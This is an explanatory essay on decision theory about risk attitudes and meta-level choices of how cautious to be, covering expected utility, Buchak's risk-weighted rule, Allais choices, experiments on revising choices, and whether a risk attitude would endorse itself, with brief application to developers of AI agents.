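# Risk attitudes about risk attitudes: how cautious to be in choosing how cautious to be

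## What a risk attitude is

A risk attitude is the way an agent weighs the spread of possible outcomes, beyond their average value, when choosing under uncertainty. A risk-averse agent prefers a sure amount of value to a gamble with the same average, a risk-neutral agent is indifferent between the two, and a risk-seeking agent prefers the gamble. Decision theorists, who study how beliefs and values should combine into choices, mostly take an agent's risk attitude as given and work out what follows from it. But people sometimes choose a risk attitude. An investor decides how boldly to invest over thirty years, a trustee decides this for somebody else's money, and the developer of an AI agent decides how boldly it will act for everyone who uses it. None of them knows how the policy will turn out, so choosing how cautious to be is itself risky, and a person can make that choice cautiously or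 boldly.

Two people can agree on how good and how likely each outcome is, yet choose differently because they have different attitudes to risk. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán 2024) describes two diners, Nate and Kate, who both value dinner at a fashionable restaurant more than twice as much as dinner at a dull one. Both think they have about a half chance of getting a table at the fashionable restaurant and are sure of getting one at the dull one. Nate tries the fashionable place and Kate goes to the dull one. Most people resemble Kate, at least where money is at stake. Clatterbuck and colleagues cite experiments by Charles Holt and Susan Laury, who gave people a list of paired lotteries and noted where each person switched from the safer lottery to the riskier one. Depending on the condition, 56 to 81 per cent of participants were risk-averse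 and 6 to 15 per cent were risk-seeking. These results show caution about money, but not whether participants were also cautious about what the money was worth to them, which is the kind of caution at issue in the philosophical dispute over risk.

### Expected utility

Suppose an agent must choose between one unit of value for sure and a gamble with a 50 per cent chance of three units and otherwise nothing. Thoma's *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* gives an example. An automated rescue centre can send its team to one accident, where it will certainly save one person, or to another, where it has a 50 per cent chance of saving three people and will otherwise save nobody.

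The standard theory of rational choice tells an agent to maximise expected utility. Utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is for the agent. The expected utility of an option is the average of the utilities of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

EU = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + pₙuₙ

The sure unit has an expected utility of 1. The gamble has an expected utility of 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 0 = 1.5, so an agent who maximises expected utility takes the gamble. The certainty equivalent of a gamble is the sure amount that an agent finds exactly as good. For this agent it is 1.5. A more cautious agent has a lower certainty equivalent, and the further it falls below 1.5, the more cautious the agent is.

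Thoma expects many people to send the team to the first accident and sees nothing irrational or immoral in that. Sending it there is even more appealing if the chance of saving three people at the other accident falls to 34 per cent. The gamble would then save 1.02 lives on average, so a risk-neutral coordinator must still take it.

### Two reasons for caution

A person can turn down a gamble for two different reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) gives the example of two coffee drinkers who both prefer one cup to a coin flip between none and two. One cannot tolerate more than one cup, so a second is worth nothing to her. The other enjoys each cup equally, but would give up a guaranteed minimum only for a very large prize.

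Expected utility theory can easily explain the first drinker's choice by diminishing utility, which means that each further unit of a good adds less utility than the one before. Suppose for now that the gamble pays out in units of some good, such as coffee or money, and that an agent's utility is the square root of the amount. The sure unit then has a utility of 1, and the gamble has an expected utility of 0.5 × √3, or about 0.87, so the agent maximises expected utility by taking the sure unit.

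The second drinker is harder to explain with expected utility. If utility measures value itself, each unit of value adds one unit of utility, so averaging utility is the same as averaging value. A curved utility function would imply that the third unit of value is worth less than the first, but then it would not be a full unit. On this reading, a maximiser of expected utility can be cautious about money, coffee or years of life, but has to be risk-neutral about value. Thoma finds this reading in most moral philosophy and in the design of artificial agents.

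Many economists instead treat utility only as a way to represent preferences. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if a person's preferences among lotteries satisfy a few conditions, there is a utility function whose average ranks the lotteries exactly as that person does. The proof does not tie this function to any independent measure of value. *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) gives the example of a person who cares only about saving lives, always prefers to save more, and counts every life equally. Even if value also rises linearly with the number of lives saved, the conditions do not require that person to maximise the expected number. Expected utility theory therefore forbids caution about value only if utility measures value, and the dispute over whether such caution is rational is about that interpretation of the theory.

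### What diminishing utility leaves out

Matthew Rabin's calibration theorem, published in 2000, makes it hard to believe that diminishing utility accounts for all the caution people show. Suppose that an expected-utility maximiser with diminishing utility would refuse, at every level of wealth, an even bet to lose $100 or gain $110. Then the same person must refuse an even bet to lose $1,000 or gain any sum. Refusing the first bet at every level of wealth implies that the value of an extra dollar falls by at least a tenth or so with every $210 of additional wealth. This decline compounds, so even enormous further gains soon add almost no utility. Many people would refuse the small bet, but almost everyone would accept the large one if the possible gain were big enough. Armendt, in *On Risk and Rationality*, takes the theorem as a strong sign that diminishing utility cannot fully explain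 ordinary risk aversion.

The best-known evidence comes from a pair of choices that the French economist Maurice Allais devised in 1952. In the usual modern version, a person first chooses between these two options:

- $1 million for sure
- an 89 per cent chance of $1 million, a 10 per cent chance of $5 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing

The same person then chooses between two others:

- an 11 per cent chance of $1 million, and otherwise nothing
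- a 10 per cent chance of $5 million, and otherwise nothing

Most people take the sure $1 million in the first choice and the chance of $5 million in the second. No assignment of utilities to the three sums makes both choices maximise expected utility. If the utility of nothing is zero and the outcomes the options share are cancelled, each choice depends on whether 0.11 times the utility of $1 million exceeds 0.10 times the utility of $5 million. The first choice implies that it does, and the second that it does not. The pair violates independence, the condition that a preference between two lotteries should stay the same when each is mixed, in the same proportion, with a third.

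Mongin (2019), in *The Allais paradox*, argues from the records of a 1952 conference in Paris that Allais was making a claim about "the rational man". Allais thought that a prudent person who understood probability could make both of the Allais choices and be right to. Since the late 1970s, economists have mostly treated the choices as a finding about human psychology instead. The distinction matters because the number of people who make these choices cannot show that the choices are rational. Ahmed, in *Lara Buchak's Risk and Rationality*, allows that the gap between the orthodox theory and common practice may have no normative importance.

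Some defenders of expected utility accept the Allais choices and redescribe the outcomes. They say that getting nothing after passing up a certain million also involves regret, which makes it worse than just getting nothing. The contradiction then disappears. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a theory that lets people distinguish outcomes this finely may end up forbidding no choices at all.

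### Risk-weighted expected utility

The philosopher Lara Buchak changes the rule for averaging outcomes and leaves the outcomes alone. In *Risk and Tradeoffs*, she first rewrites expected utility so that the value of a two-outcome gamble equals its worst outcome plus the possible gain above that, with the gain weighted by its probability. For the gamble on three units this gives 0 + 0.5 × (3 − 0) = 1.5, as before. But the weight on a gain may not have to equal its probability, because two agents can agree about how good and how likely each outcome is and still differ over how much a possible gain should count against a guaranteed minimum.

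Buchak's rule, risk-weighted expected utility (REU), therefore passes the probability through a risk function r before using it as a weight. With the outcomes ranked from worst to best, u₁ ≤ u₂ ≤ … ≤ uₙ:

REU = u₁ + r(P(at least u₂))(u₂ − u₁) + r(P(at least u₃))(u₃ − u₂) + … + r(P(at least uₙ))(uₙ − uₙ₋₁)

The function must satisfy r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1, and it must never fall as the probability rises. If r(p) = p, the rule reduces to expected utility. If r(p) = p², gains that come only in the better states get less weight than their probability, and the agent is risk-averse. The gamble is then worth 0.5² × 3 = 0.75, so the agent takes the sure unit. Since a sure amount is worth itself under any risk function, 0.75 is also the gamble's certainty equivalent. This agent would need about a 58 per cent chance of the three units to give up the sure one, while a risk-neutral agent would need only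 a one-in-three chance.

Under r(p) = p², the REU of any gamble is the expected value of the worse result from two independent draws. The worse result reaches a given level only if both draws do, which has probability p² if each draw has probability p of reaching it. In the case of the three units, two draws can come out in four equally likely ways, and only one gives three units both times, so the REU is a quarter of three, or 0.75. Cubing the probability gives the expected worst result of three draws, and as the power rises further, the agent comes closer to considering only the worst that could happen.

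*Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance* (Buchak 2017) gives an example with more outcomes. A person with a dull, secure job worth 4 considers joining a start-up, which has a 20 per cent chance of being worth 1, a 50 per cent chance of 4, a 29 per cent chance of 6 and a 1 per cent chance of 7. The averages barely differ, so the choice depends on the person's risk function.

| Risk function | Attitude | Even chance of three units, against 1 for sure | Start-up, against 4 for sure |
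|---|---|---|---|
| r(p) = p² | risk-averse | 0.75: takes the sure unit | 3.10: stays |
| r(p) = p | risk-neutral | 1.5: gambles | 4.01: joins |
| r(p) = √p | risk-seeking | 2.12: gambles | 4.88: joins |

In Buchak's theory, the probabilities express what the agent believes, and the risk function expresses how much the states with better outcomes matter to the decision. An agent who squares probabilities is therefore not pessimistic about the odds. The agent also does not treat safety as an additional good, since all the value lies in the outcomes.

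The agent who squares probabilities and the agent with square-root utility both value the gamble for three units at 0.75 units. They choose differently if every outcome improves by one unit, so the choice is between two units for sure and an even chance of four or one. The square-root agent now gambles, because an average utility of 1.5 exceeds √2, or about 1.41. The possible loss matters less to this agent when it has more of the good. The agent who squares probabilities values the new gamble at 1 + 0.25 × 3 = 1.75 and still takes the sure two. A series of choices can therefore reveal which kind of caution an agent has, though a single choice seldom does.

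REU also permits the Allais choices. Let $1 million have a utility of 1 and $5 million a utility of 2. With r(p) = p², the first gamble is worth 0.99² + 0.10² = 0.9901, slightly less than the sure million. In the second choice, the chance of $5 million is worth 0.02 and the chance of $1 million is worth 0.0121. This result depends on both kinds of caution. If $5 million had five times the utility of $1 million, the same agent would gamble in the first choice too.

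### Whether caution about value is rational

Orthodox theorists reply that a rule can fit common choices and still be a bad rule. One of their arguments, made by Leonard Savage and later John Broome, is that a reason to prefer one option must come from the states in which the options differ. If the Allais options are set up as a draw from a hundred numbered tickets, then within each choice, tickets 1 to 89 pay the same whichever option the person takes. On this view, those 89 tickets should not affect the choice. Buchak holds that they matter, because whether an option guarantees a million depends on all the tickets together. It is hard to see how either side could persuade the other, since the orthodox premise is close to the condition in dispute.

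Thoma, in *Decision Theory*, reports an argument by Richard Pettigrew that if utility includes everything an agent cares about, the agent should be guided by the best available estimate of how much utility an option will bring. On his argument, that estimate is the ordinary expectation, because it comes closer to the truth than an estimate formed by any other weighting, however things turn out. This has force if valuing a gamble means estimating what it will yield. Buchak instead takes a gamble's value to be how well it serves as a means to the agent's ends, and two people may judge that differently without either misestimating anything.

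The argument that causes the most difficulty for Buchak's side concerns choices spread over time. Suppose that the agent who squares probabilities will make the first Allais choice only after learning whether the ticket is one of the first 89. Beforehand, the agent plans to take the million. If the ticket turns out to be among the last eleven, the agent must choose between $1 million for sure and a ten-in-eleven chance of $5 million. The agent now values that chance at about 1.65, against 1 for the million, and abandons the plan. An agent who foresaw this would give up some value, up to about 0.01 on this scale, to avoid having the later choice. An expected-utility maximiser never has reason to give up value to avoid a choice like this.

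Buchak's defenders can reply in two ways. They can say that the agent should make a plan at the start and stick to it, which avoids the loss, or they can accept that the order of events sometimes affects what it is rational to do. The first reply seems better, but it works only for agents who can hold themselves to a plan. Caution about value still leaves agents who reconsider at every step worse off by their own standards.

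Buchak argues that utilities and probabilities do not by themselves settle how to combine the two. Averaging is one way, and she finds no special reason to privilege it. She still considers some attitudes unreasonable. A person who never leaves the house for fear of a road accident may be perfectly coherent, as someone with bizarre but consistent beliefs is, but they are unreasonable because they give the worst case too much weight. Buchak sees a wide range of reasonable attitudes between that person's and the reckless gambler's, with no sharp border. An agent with any attitude in that range has made no mistake about the value of the outcomes or their chances, and so cannot use either to work out which attitude to have.

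## What it means to be cautious or bold about one's own caution

Some people still have to choose a risk attitude, and because the choice can turn out well or badly, they can be cautious or bold in making it. In their 2024 work on AI agents, Clatterbuck and colleagues discuss developers who cannot match every user's attitude, either because they do not know it or because one product serves many different people. Such developers will treat some bold users too cautiously or some cautious users too boldly. Many people feel that treating a cautious person boldly is worse. Clatterbuck and colleagues answer that this feeling already assumes strong risk aversion, because a missed gain can matter to a user as much as a loss. The relevant question, they write, is then what the developer's own risk preferences are. A footnote calls this "risk aversion at the meta-level" and adds that one can be risk-averse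 or risk-seeking in selecting a risk attitude.

They compare the developer's position to a choice between two tuberculosis tests. One test wrongly flags 1 per cent of healthy patients and misses 10 per cent of sick ones. The other wrongly flags 10 per cent and misses only 1 per cent. A doctor who thinks a missed case is far worse than needless treatment should pick the second test. Even a risk-neutral doctor would pick it if missed cases are bad enough, so the choice need not involve risk aversion. The comparison shows that one error can be worse than another. Caution at the meta-level has to be a further response to the spread of possible results, after the chooser has accounted for how good or bad each result is.

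### A definition

A meta-level risk attitude is the attitude someone applies when choosing among first-order risk attitudes. Stating it exactly requires a set of attitudes to choose from (such as r(p) = p² and r(p) = p), an uncertain result for adopting each one, and a rule that ranks those results. Each result consists of the values that adopting the attitude might lead to and the probability of each. If the rule is REU, it evaluates these results as it would any gamble, but with its own risk function, m, which need not be in the set.

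Someone choosing between risk attitudes is cautious at the meta-level if they prefer an attitude with a sure result to one with an uncertain result that has the same average, and bold if they prefer the uncertain one.

Suppose an adviser must choose for a client between one unit of value for sure and an even chance of three units. The client is equally likely to be risk-neutral or to square probabilities, and the adviser cannot find out which. The result of adopting an attitude is the client's own certainty equivalent for the option the adviser then picks. As before, the gamble is worth 1.5 to the risk-neutral client and 0.75 to the cautious one.

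| Attitude the adviser adopts | Result if the client is cautious | Result if the client is risk-neutral | Value if m(p) = p | Value if m(p) = p² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r(p) = p²: takes the sure unit | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| r(p) = p: gambles | 0.75 | 1.5 | 1.125 | 0.94 |

An adviser who is risk-neutral at the meta-level adopts the risk-neutral attitude, and one who is cautious at that level adopts the cautious attitude. The two advisers agree about the client, the odds and how much each option would be worth to each kind of client, and differ only in how they weigh the spread of results. The risk-neutral adviser would gamble for the client if the chance that the client was risk-neutral were more than one in three, while the cautious adviser would need a chance of about 58 per cent.

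Too much caution is the worse error in this example. A risk-neutral client whom the adviser treats as cautious gets 1 instead of 1.5, while a cautious client whom the adviser treats as risk-neutral gets 0.75 instead of 1. A cautious adviser risks the worse error anyway, because taking the sure unit guarantees a result of 1.

The answer changes if the adviser cares only about the mismatch, measured by how far the client falls short of what a perfect match would have given. The shortfall is then either 0 or 0.5 under the cautious attitude, and either 0.25 or 0 under the risk-neutral one. With m(p) = p², these gambles are worth about −0.38 and −0.19, so an adviser who is cautious at the meta-level now picks the risk-neutral attitude and gambles on the client's behalf. Being cautious about one's caution therefore does not always lead to more caution. It depends on what the chooser counts as a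 bad result, which Clatterbuck and colleagues' footnote leaves open.

Economists use the phrase "higher-order risk preferences" for certain attitudes to ordinary gambles, chiefly prudence and temperance. A prudent person who has to accept a fair coin flip to win or lose a small sum would rather face it when rich than when poor. A temperate person who has to accept two such flips would rather face one in each of two equally likely situations than both in the same one. The term "higher-order" comes from expected utility theory, where these traits depend on the third and fourth derivatives of the utility function. A person can have both traits without ever considering which risk attitude to adopt.

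Ambiguity aversion is also different. An ambiguity-averse person dislikes not knowing the probabilities, and might refuse to bet on an urn with an unknown mix of red and black balls but accept a bet on one with fifty of each. The adviser in the example knows that the odds are exactly even and still has to decide how to weigh the spread. Aversion to risk and aversion to ambiguity do tend to go together. *Learning about the Ellsberg Paradox reduces, but does not abolish, ambiguity aversion* reports a correlation of 0.49 between attitudes to the two among 119 participants. After instruction about the urns, participants picked the option with the higher reward in most trials but not all, so ambiguity aversion seems to be more than a misunderstanding. An adviser who had no idea how likely the client was to be cautious would face ambiguity as well as risk.

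### Where the uncertainty comes from

An investor choosing a risk attitude for her own savings knows whose attitude counts, but not which decisions she will use it for. Boldness may serve her well if the next thirty years bring many small, favourable gambles, but badly if an early loss ruins her. This is ordinary uncertainty about facts, and evidence can reduce it. Clatterbuck and colleagues note that someone who makes the safe choice for every investment will very probably end up with much less than someone whose portfolio includes riskier ones. They also suggest that developers of AI travel assistants with different risk attitudes record the percentage of flights missed and the average time spent in airports. Those figures would give a user a fair idea of what each attitude leads to.

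An adviser may know a lot about markets and still not know which risk attitude to match. Sometimes the adviser lacks a fact about the client, as in the example above, and sometimes the question is ethical, such as whether a trustee should follow the attitude of the person who left the money or of the person who will live on it. The difficulty can arise even with one client who answers every question honestly. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe a client who is risk-averse about short-term losses, and so prefers certificates of deposit to shares, but is also risk-averse about how much money there will be at retirement. Deferring to one of these attitudes may conflict with deferring to the other, so the adviser has to decide which to treat as the client's attitude for this purpose.

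A person can also be unsure which attitude is correct. Someone who finds both expected utility theory and Buchak's alternative plausible, for example, is in a state of normative uncertainty. Track records are much less help with this kind of doubt, because the two theories give different standards for judging the same record. If bold choices gained slightly more on average than cautious ones but with a far wider spread, an orthodox theorist would count that as a success for boldness, while a theorist who permits caution about value need not. The adviser's table could describe this case too, with two possible standards in place of two possible clients, but that would require putting values from rival standards on one scale, and it is not obvious that anyone can do that.

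### Whether there is a second level at all

A sceptic can object that a meta-level risk attitude is only an ordinary risk attitude under another name. The argument runs as follows:

1. Adopting a risk attitude is an act, and its results are uncertain.
2. An agent's ordinary risk attitude already settles how that agent ranks acts with uncertain results.
3. So it already settles how the agent ranks the adoption of each attitude.
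4. A separate meta-level attitude would either give the same ranking, and so do no work, or give a different one, and so leave the agent ranking the same acts in two ways.

The second level therefore reduces to the first, as the simplest case seems to confirm. Suppose a person will use the attitude only once, for herself, to choose between the sure unit and the even chance of three. She gets three units or nothing if she adopts the risk-neutral attitude, and one unit if she adopts the cautious one. Choosing between the attitudes is the same as making the original choice, so she will adopt the cautious attitude if she squares probabilities and the risk-neutral one if she is risk-neutral.

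Premise 2 is the one to question, because it assumes that a person has a single risk attitude that covers every kind of act. Armendt asks how far a risk function's authority extends across a person's decisions. An adviser might invest her own savings boldly but insist on caution when she sets a policy for clients. Different people bear the risk in each case, so she is not ranking the same acts in two ways. The sceptic can reply that she still has one attitude, which is sensitive to whose money is at stake. But on either description, nobody could work out how she will choose for clients from how she chooses for herself, so the idea of a meta-level attitude refers to a further fact about her.

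A person who chooses only for herself may also worry, apart from how her gambles turn out, that the risk attitude she adopts will come to seem alien to her. The sceptic can treat this mismatch as one more bad outcome, which the person can weigh with the others using her ordinary risk attitude.

The sceptic has more difficulty with the worry that her attitude is mistaken. Suppose she thinks r(p) = p and r(p) = p² are equally likely to be the correct risk function. If she now squares probabilities, her ordinary attitude is one of the two candidates. Using it to weigh the danger that it is the wrong one would assume an answer to the question she is unsure about. If she uses another rule, that rule is her meta-level attitude. The sceptic could say that whatever rule she uses is by definition her ordinary attitude. Premise 2 would then be true, but it would no longer imply that her choices among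 gambles settle her choice among attitudes.

The objection is therefore strongest against someone who chooses for herself, cares only about outcomes and has no doubts about her own attitude. She needs no second attitude, but she would not necessarily adopt the one she already has. When she uses the attitude she applies to single choices to rank whole policies, a different attitude may come out best. An attitude is self-endorsing if it comes out best in its own ranking.

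### Preferences about preferences

People also judge their attitudes without using them to choose anything. Kate, who goes to the dull restaurant, may wish that she were more like Nate. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey showed how to describe such wishes in a 1974 paper on preferences among preferences. In his decision theory, people have preferences about which propositions are true, including propositions about their own preferences. A smoker can therefore prefer smoking to abstaining and also prefer to have the opposite preference. These two preferences are consistent because the first compares smoking with abstaining and the second compares two states of the smoker's own mind.

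Amartya Sen, the economist and philosopher, reached a similar idea by criticising economic theory. *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006) reproduces a passage from Sen's 1977 essay "Rational Fools" about how economists expect a person's preference ordering to reflect their interests, represent their welfare, summarise what they think they should do and describe what they actually do. "Can one preference ordering do all these things?" Sen asks. Sen proposes a meta-ranking, which ranks possible preference orderings, for instance by how moral it would be to act on them. One application is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two people does better by cheating whatever the other does, but both do worse if both cheat than if both cooperate. If both act as though they preferred to cooperate, because they rank that preference as more moral, both end up better off even by their original preferences.

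These ideas answer the claim that a person can rank things on only one level, but they do not yet show that the upper level contains a risk attitude. Kate may wish to be bolder just because she admires bold people, without any view about how badly boldness might turn out. *A Representation of Preference over Preferences and the Act of Choosing* (Ji, 2025) gives axioms for a person who values the act of choosing itself, so that willingly giving up one thing for another matters apart from what the person ends up with. Such a person could rank risk attitudes while certain of what each would lead to. Kate has a meta-level risk attitude only if her ranking depends on the spread of possible results.

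Wishing for a different attitude may also not change what a person does. Kate's wish matters to her choices only if she can do something to become bolder, or at least to act more boldly. If she can, the wish is one more reason for or against doing it, and she must weigh it against others, including the dinners she may miss.

### Whether a person can choose an attitude

Few people can become bolder just by deciding to, but it is much easier to act on an attitude one does not have. A nervous investor can pick the aggressive fund from her employer's list of conservative, moderate and aggressive funds, and then avoid looking at the balance. She has adopted a policy that a bolder person would have chosen, much as Sen's two prisoners act on preferences that are not their own. The definition of a meta-level attitude requires only that people adopt an attitude in this sense. It fits a trustee or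 a developer better than it fits an investor, because they set a policy that someone or something else will carry out, and so have no feelings of their own to overcome each time.

It also matters whether a risk attitude is a strategy or something closer to a taste. Buchak, in a passage quoted by Clatterbuck and colleagues, treats it as a strategy. Some people care more about the worst case because they think that guaranteeing something of moderate value is a better way to get what they want than making something of very high value merely possible. Clatterbuck and colleagues illustrate the rival view with Pat, who reaches the airport three hours before a flight, and Matt, who arrives one hour before. The two dislike waiting equally and dislike missing flights equally. If they differ only in strategy, they just have different methods of balancing the two. But Pat also seems to mind waiting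 less *because* it is the safer course, which suggests that she values safety in itself. *What is risk aversion* argues for a view of this second kind, on which attitudes to risk are not wholly distinct from desires for things for their own sake.

If risk attitudes are strategies, a person can be uncertain about which one works best. It is less clear what would make one attitude a better choice than another if they are tastes. She could ask which taste would be the most satisfying to have, but the answer would depend on whether she judges by her present tastes or by those she is about to acquire.

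The distinction also affects what the chooser is risking. Clatterbuck and colleagues imagine a cautious client whose financial adviser secretly makes a reckless bet with the client's retirement savings. The bet pays off, leaving the client slightly richer than a safe investment would have. They suggest that if the client's attitude is only a strategy for getting money, the client has lost nothing of value, whereas if the client dislikes risk in itself, the bet was bad for the client however it turned out. The first claim seems hasty. People assess a strategy before they know the result, so a client can complain that the adviser chose a poor means to the client's ends and was lucky. But the example does show why advisers may disagree about the figures in the table above. An adviser who thinks mismatch is bad in itself will enter the client's certainty equivalents. One who thinks only the final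 sums matter will enter three units or nothing for the gamble, whichever kind of client it is, and so has no reason to find out the client's attitude.

### What people do when they reconsider

Experiments have not yet measured how cautious people are in choosing how cautious to be, but several have asked people to endorse a general rule for risky choices or to revise choices they have already made. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) studied 110 people, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University. Participants first saw a series of rules for choosing between lotteries and decided, for each rule, whether to let it make a choice for them or to make that choice themselves. They knew only that the lotteries could pay between $0 and $30 with any probabilities, not which decisions the rule would apply to. Six of the rules were standard conditions of rational choice, and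 six were their opposites, included to catch people who would agree to anything. Participants accepted the standard rules about 85 per cent of the time and the opposites about 10 per cent.

Participants then made 33 choices among lotteries and often broke rules they had accepted. The experimenters showed them each conflict and let them change the choice, drop the rule, do both or do nothing. In 47 per cent of cases, participants changed their choices to fit the rule. They dropped the rule in 13 per cent and left the conflict unresolved in 37 per cent. Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that many violations are mistakes by people's own standards.

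The pattern is weaker for independence, the condition that the Allais choices violate and that matters most for the dispute about caution. Although 83 per cent of participants accepted independence, when their choices conflicted with it they changed the choices in only 34 per cent of cases, dropped independence in 16 per cent and left the conflict unresolved in 47 per cent. In an online follow-up with 500 people, participants changed their choices to fit independence 31 per cent of the time and to fit its opposite just as often, which may only show that they were willing to follow any rule.

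In *Reconsidering mistakes*, Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) reanalysed the original data one rule at a time. People revised their choices to fit the standard rule more readily than to fit its opposite in only two of the six cases. One was transitivity, which requires that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. The other requires that someone who picks an option from three still picks it when one of the others is removed. A new experiment with 451 people confirmed the result for the second rule. For independence, Bayle and colleagues found no evidence that people see their violations as mistakes. They suspect that many participants don't notice they have broken the rule because it is too complicated. Some figures from the online study also suggest real disagreement with the rule. Participants who scored below average on a test of reflective thinking were about twice as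 likely to change their choices as to drop the rule, but those who scored above average did each about equally often.

In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) divided independence into six simpler conditions to deal with the complexity. They gave 596 Cornell University students hypothetical choices about investing for retirement, presented the same choices in different ways and then asked about any inconsistencies. Two to four weeks later, 237 students repeated the exercise. These students revised 46 per cent of their inconsistent choices but only 1.9 per cent of their consistent ones when given the same chance, so they were not changing answers merely because they had been asked. By the end, inconsistencies had fallen from 22.4 to 8.4 per cent of those possible.

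Reflection brought the students closer to expected utility theory on most points, but they violated one of the six conditions as often after reflection as before. That condition requires people to ignore what would have happened in circumstances that did not arise. This seems close to the disagreement between Savage and Buchak over whether the 89 tickets that pay the same either way can matter to an Allais choice.

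The students also became more consistent without becoming noticeably bolder or more cautious on average, although Benjamin and colleagues describe their estimates of average risk aversion as noisy. An optimistic interpretation is that each student had an underlying attitude to risk that careless answers had obscured. If it is right, an adviser could discover a client's attitude by asking the client to reconsider.

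Chater, Johansson and Hall (2011), in *The Non-Existence of Risk Attitude*, argue that people have no underlying risk attitude to discover. People make almost unrelated choices when the same risk is presented as a gamble, an investment or an insurance problem. They also tend to pick a low-to-middle option from whatever range they see, even when every option in one range is riskier than every option in another. In experiments on "choice blindness", researchers used sleight of hand to give people the option they had rejected. Most participants did not notice, and went on to explain why they had chosen it. Chater and colleagues also describe a similar study of risky choices, which was still in progress when they wrote. Participants accepted false reports of how much risk they had taken, then shifted their later choices to match. Chater and colleagues conclude that people copy what they and others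 have done before, and that their choices are consistent only across situations that look alike.

This account could also explain the Cornell results. Seeing two conflicting answers side by side may have prompted students to make them agree, and they may later have copied the answers they had settled on. The procedure would then have produced their consistency. The experiments so far do not rule this out, though copying does not easily explain why the students resolved most kinds of inconsistency but kept one.

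If Chater and colleagues are right, a client may have no definite attitude to risk for an adviser to match. The adviser would still have to choose a policy, and some policies would still be riskier than others. An investor could still adopt a rule for her future choices and keep to it, but she would have to judge it by its likely results and could not defend it as an expression of how cautious she really was.

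## Whether a risk attitude would choose itself

A person who chooses only for herself and has no doubts about her risk attitude may still find that it is not self-endorsing. When she uses it to rank all the attitudes open to her, another may rank higher. In the notation for meta-level choices, m is the same function as r in this case, and r is self-endorsing if ranking by m puts r at the top.

Whether a risk attitude would choose itself depends on which decisions the agent expects to face. If she will face only one and knows what it is, choosing an attitude is the same as making that decision, so every attitude would choose itself. An attitude can fail to choose itself only when she has to adopt one for several decisions at once, or before she knows which decision she will face.

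### Why expected utility passes

Suppose that the agent maximises expected utility and that one of n possible decisions will come up. Let qᵢ be the probability of decision i, and let Uᵢ(b) be the expected utility of the option that someone with attitude b would pick in it. The expected utility of adopting b is then:

q₁U₁(b) + q₂U₂(b) + … + qₙUₙ(b)

If she keeps her own attitude, she will pick the option with the highest expected utility in every decision. No other attitude can give a higher Uᵢ for any i, and because probabilities are never negative, no other attitude can give a higher sum. This holds whatever the decisions are and however likely each one is. For a sequence of decisions, the argument starts at the last one, where the option with the highest expected utility is best given everything that has happened. Given how she will choose then, the same is true at the decision before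 it, and so on back to the first.

The proof works only if her utilities attach to final outcomes, so that she counts everything she ends up with and nothing else, and do not change along the way. Adopting an attitude must also have no side effects. It may change which options she picks, but not which decisions she faces, how she feels about them or how other people treat her.

The condition about final outcomes matters to anyone with diminishing marginal utility. An agent with square-root utility who owns nothing prefers one sure unit to an even chance of three units or nothing. But she prefers three independent gambles of this kind, which have an average utility of 1.94, to three sure units, which have a utility of √3, or about 1.73. If she treated each gamble as though she owned nothing else, she would refuse all three and do worse by her own standard, so she endorses her attitude only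 if she applies it to the total she ends up with.

The proof does not require utility to be proportional to value, so even a very cautious agent passes the test if her caution comes from a curved utility function whose average she maximises. The test favours averaging over other ways of combining outcomes, but this does not mean it favours boldness.

### How squaring probabilities fails

Now take the agent who follows REU with r(p) = p². She must settle in advance how to act in three independent copies of the same choice, between one unit for sure and an even chance of three. Considered singly, each gamble is worth 0.75 to her, so if she adopts her own attitude and applies it to one choice at a time, she will take three sure units. If she adopts the risk-neutral attitude, she will take all three gambles. The chance of winning at least once is then 7/8, the chance of winning at least twice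 is 4/8, and the chance of winning every time is 1/8. Squaring these and multiplying by three units gives:

3 × (49 + 16 + 1)/64 = 3.09

She therefore ranks the risk-neutral attitude above her own. She ranks r(p) = p^1.5 as high as the risk-neutral one, since an agent with that milder caution also takes each gamble.

| Number of choices | Value of always taking the sure unit | Value of always gambling, if r(p) = p² | Value per gamble |
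|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.88 | 0.94 |
| 3 | 3 | 3.09 | 1.03 |
| 10 | 10 | 12.36 | 1.24 |
| 100 | 100 | 141.55 | 1.42 |

The value per gamble rises towards the average of 1.5 because good and bad luck partly cancel. Zhao's *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value* explains that the average total grows in proportion to the number of gambles, but the total's standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, grows only with the square root of that number. This agent's deduction for risk depends on the spread of the total, so the deduction per gamble shrinks. Luck cancels in this way only if the gambles are independent. If a single coin toss settled all three, they would together be worth 2.25 to her and she would keep her own attitude.

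One might blame this failure on her habit of looking at the gambles one at a time, which would also lead the square-root agent astray. A second case removes that excuse, because it contains only one choice. A coin toss will either give her ten units or bring her to the usual choice between one unit for sure and an even chance of three. Before the toss, she can work out the REU of each plan:

- Take the sure unit if the choice arises: 1 + 0.5² × 9 = 3.25
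- Gamble if the choice arises: 0.75² × 3 + 0.5² × 7 = 3.44

Before the toss, she prefers to plan on gambling. But if she loses the toss and reaches the choice, she values the gamble at 0.75 and the sure unit at 1, so she wants the sure unit. A risk-neutral agent would gamble, so before the toss she again ranks risk neutrality above her own attitude. She would pay up to 0.19 units to have somebody hold her to the plan.

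Her ranking reverses because her rule gives extra weight to the worst outcomes. Before the toss, losing the gamble would put her in the worst quarter of all the possibilities, but once she has lost the toss, it would put her in the worst half of those that remain. A risk-neutral agent values the two plans at 5.5 and 5.75 before the toss. This gap is half of what it will be if the choice arises, because the choice has only a half chance of arising, but the agent's preference is the same at both times.

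An agent who squares probabilities may also want her later self to be more cautious. Suppose the toss gives her one unit instead of ten, and the prize in the gamble is five units instead of three. Planning to play safe guarantees one unit, while planning to gamble is worth only 0.81. But if she reaches the choice, the gamble is worth 1.25, so she wants to take it. The agent who made the Allais choices likewise planned to take the million and then abandoned the plan.

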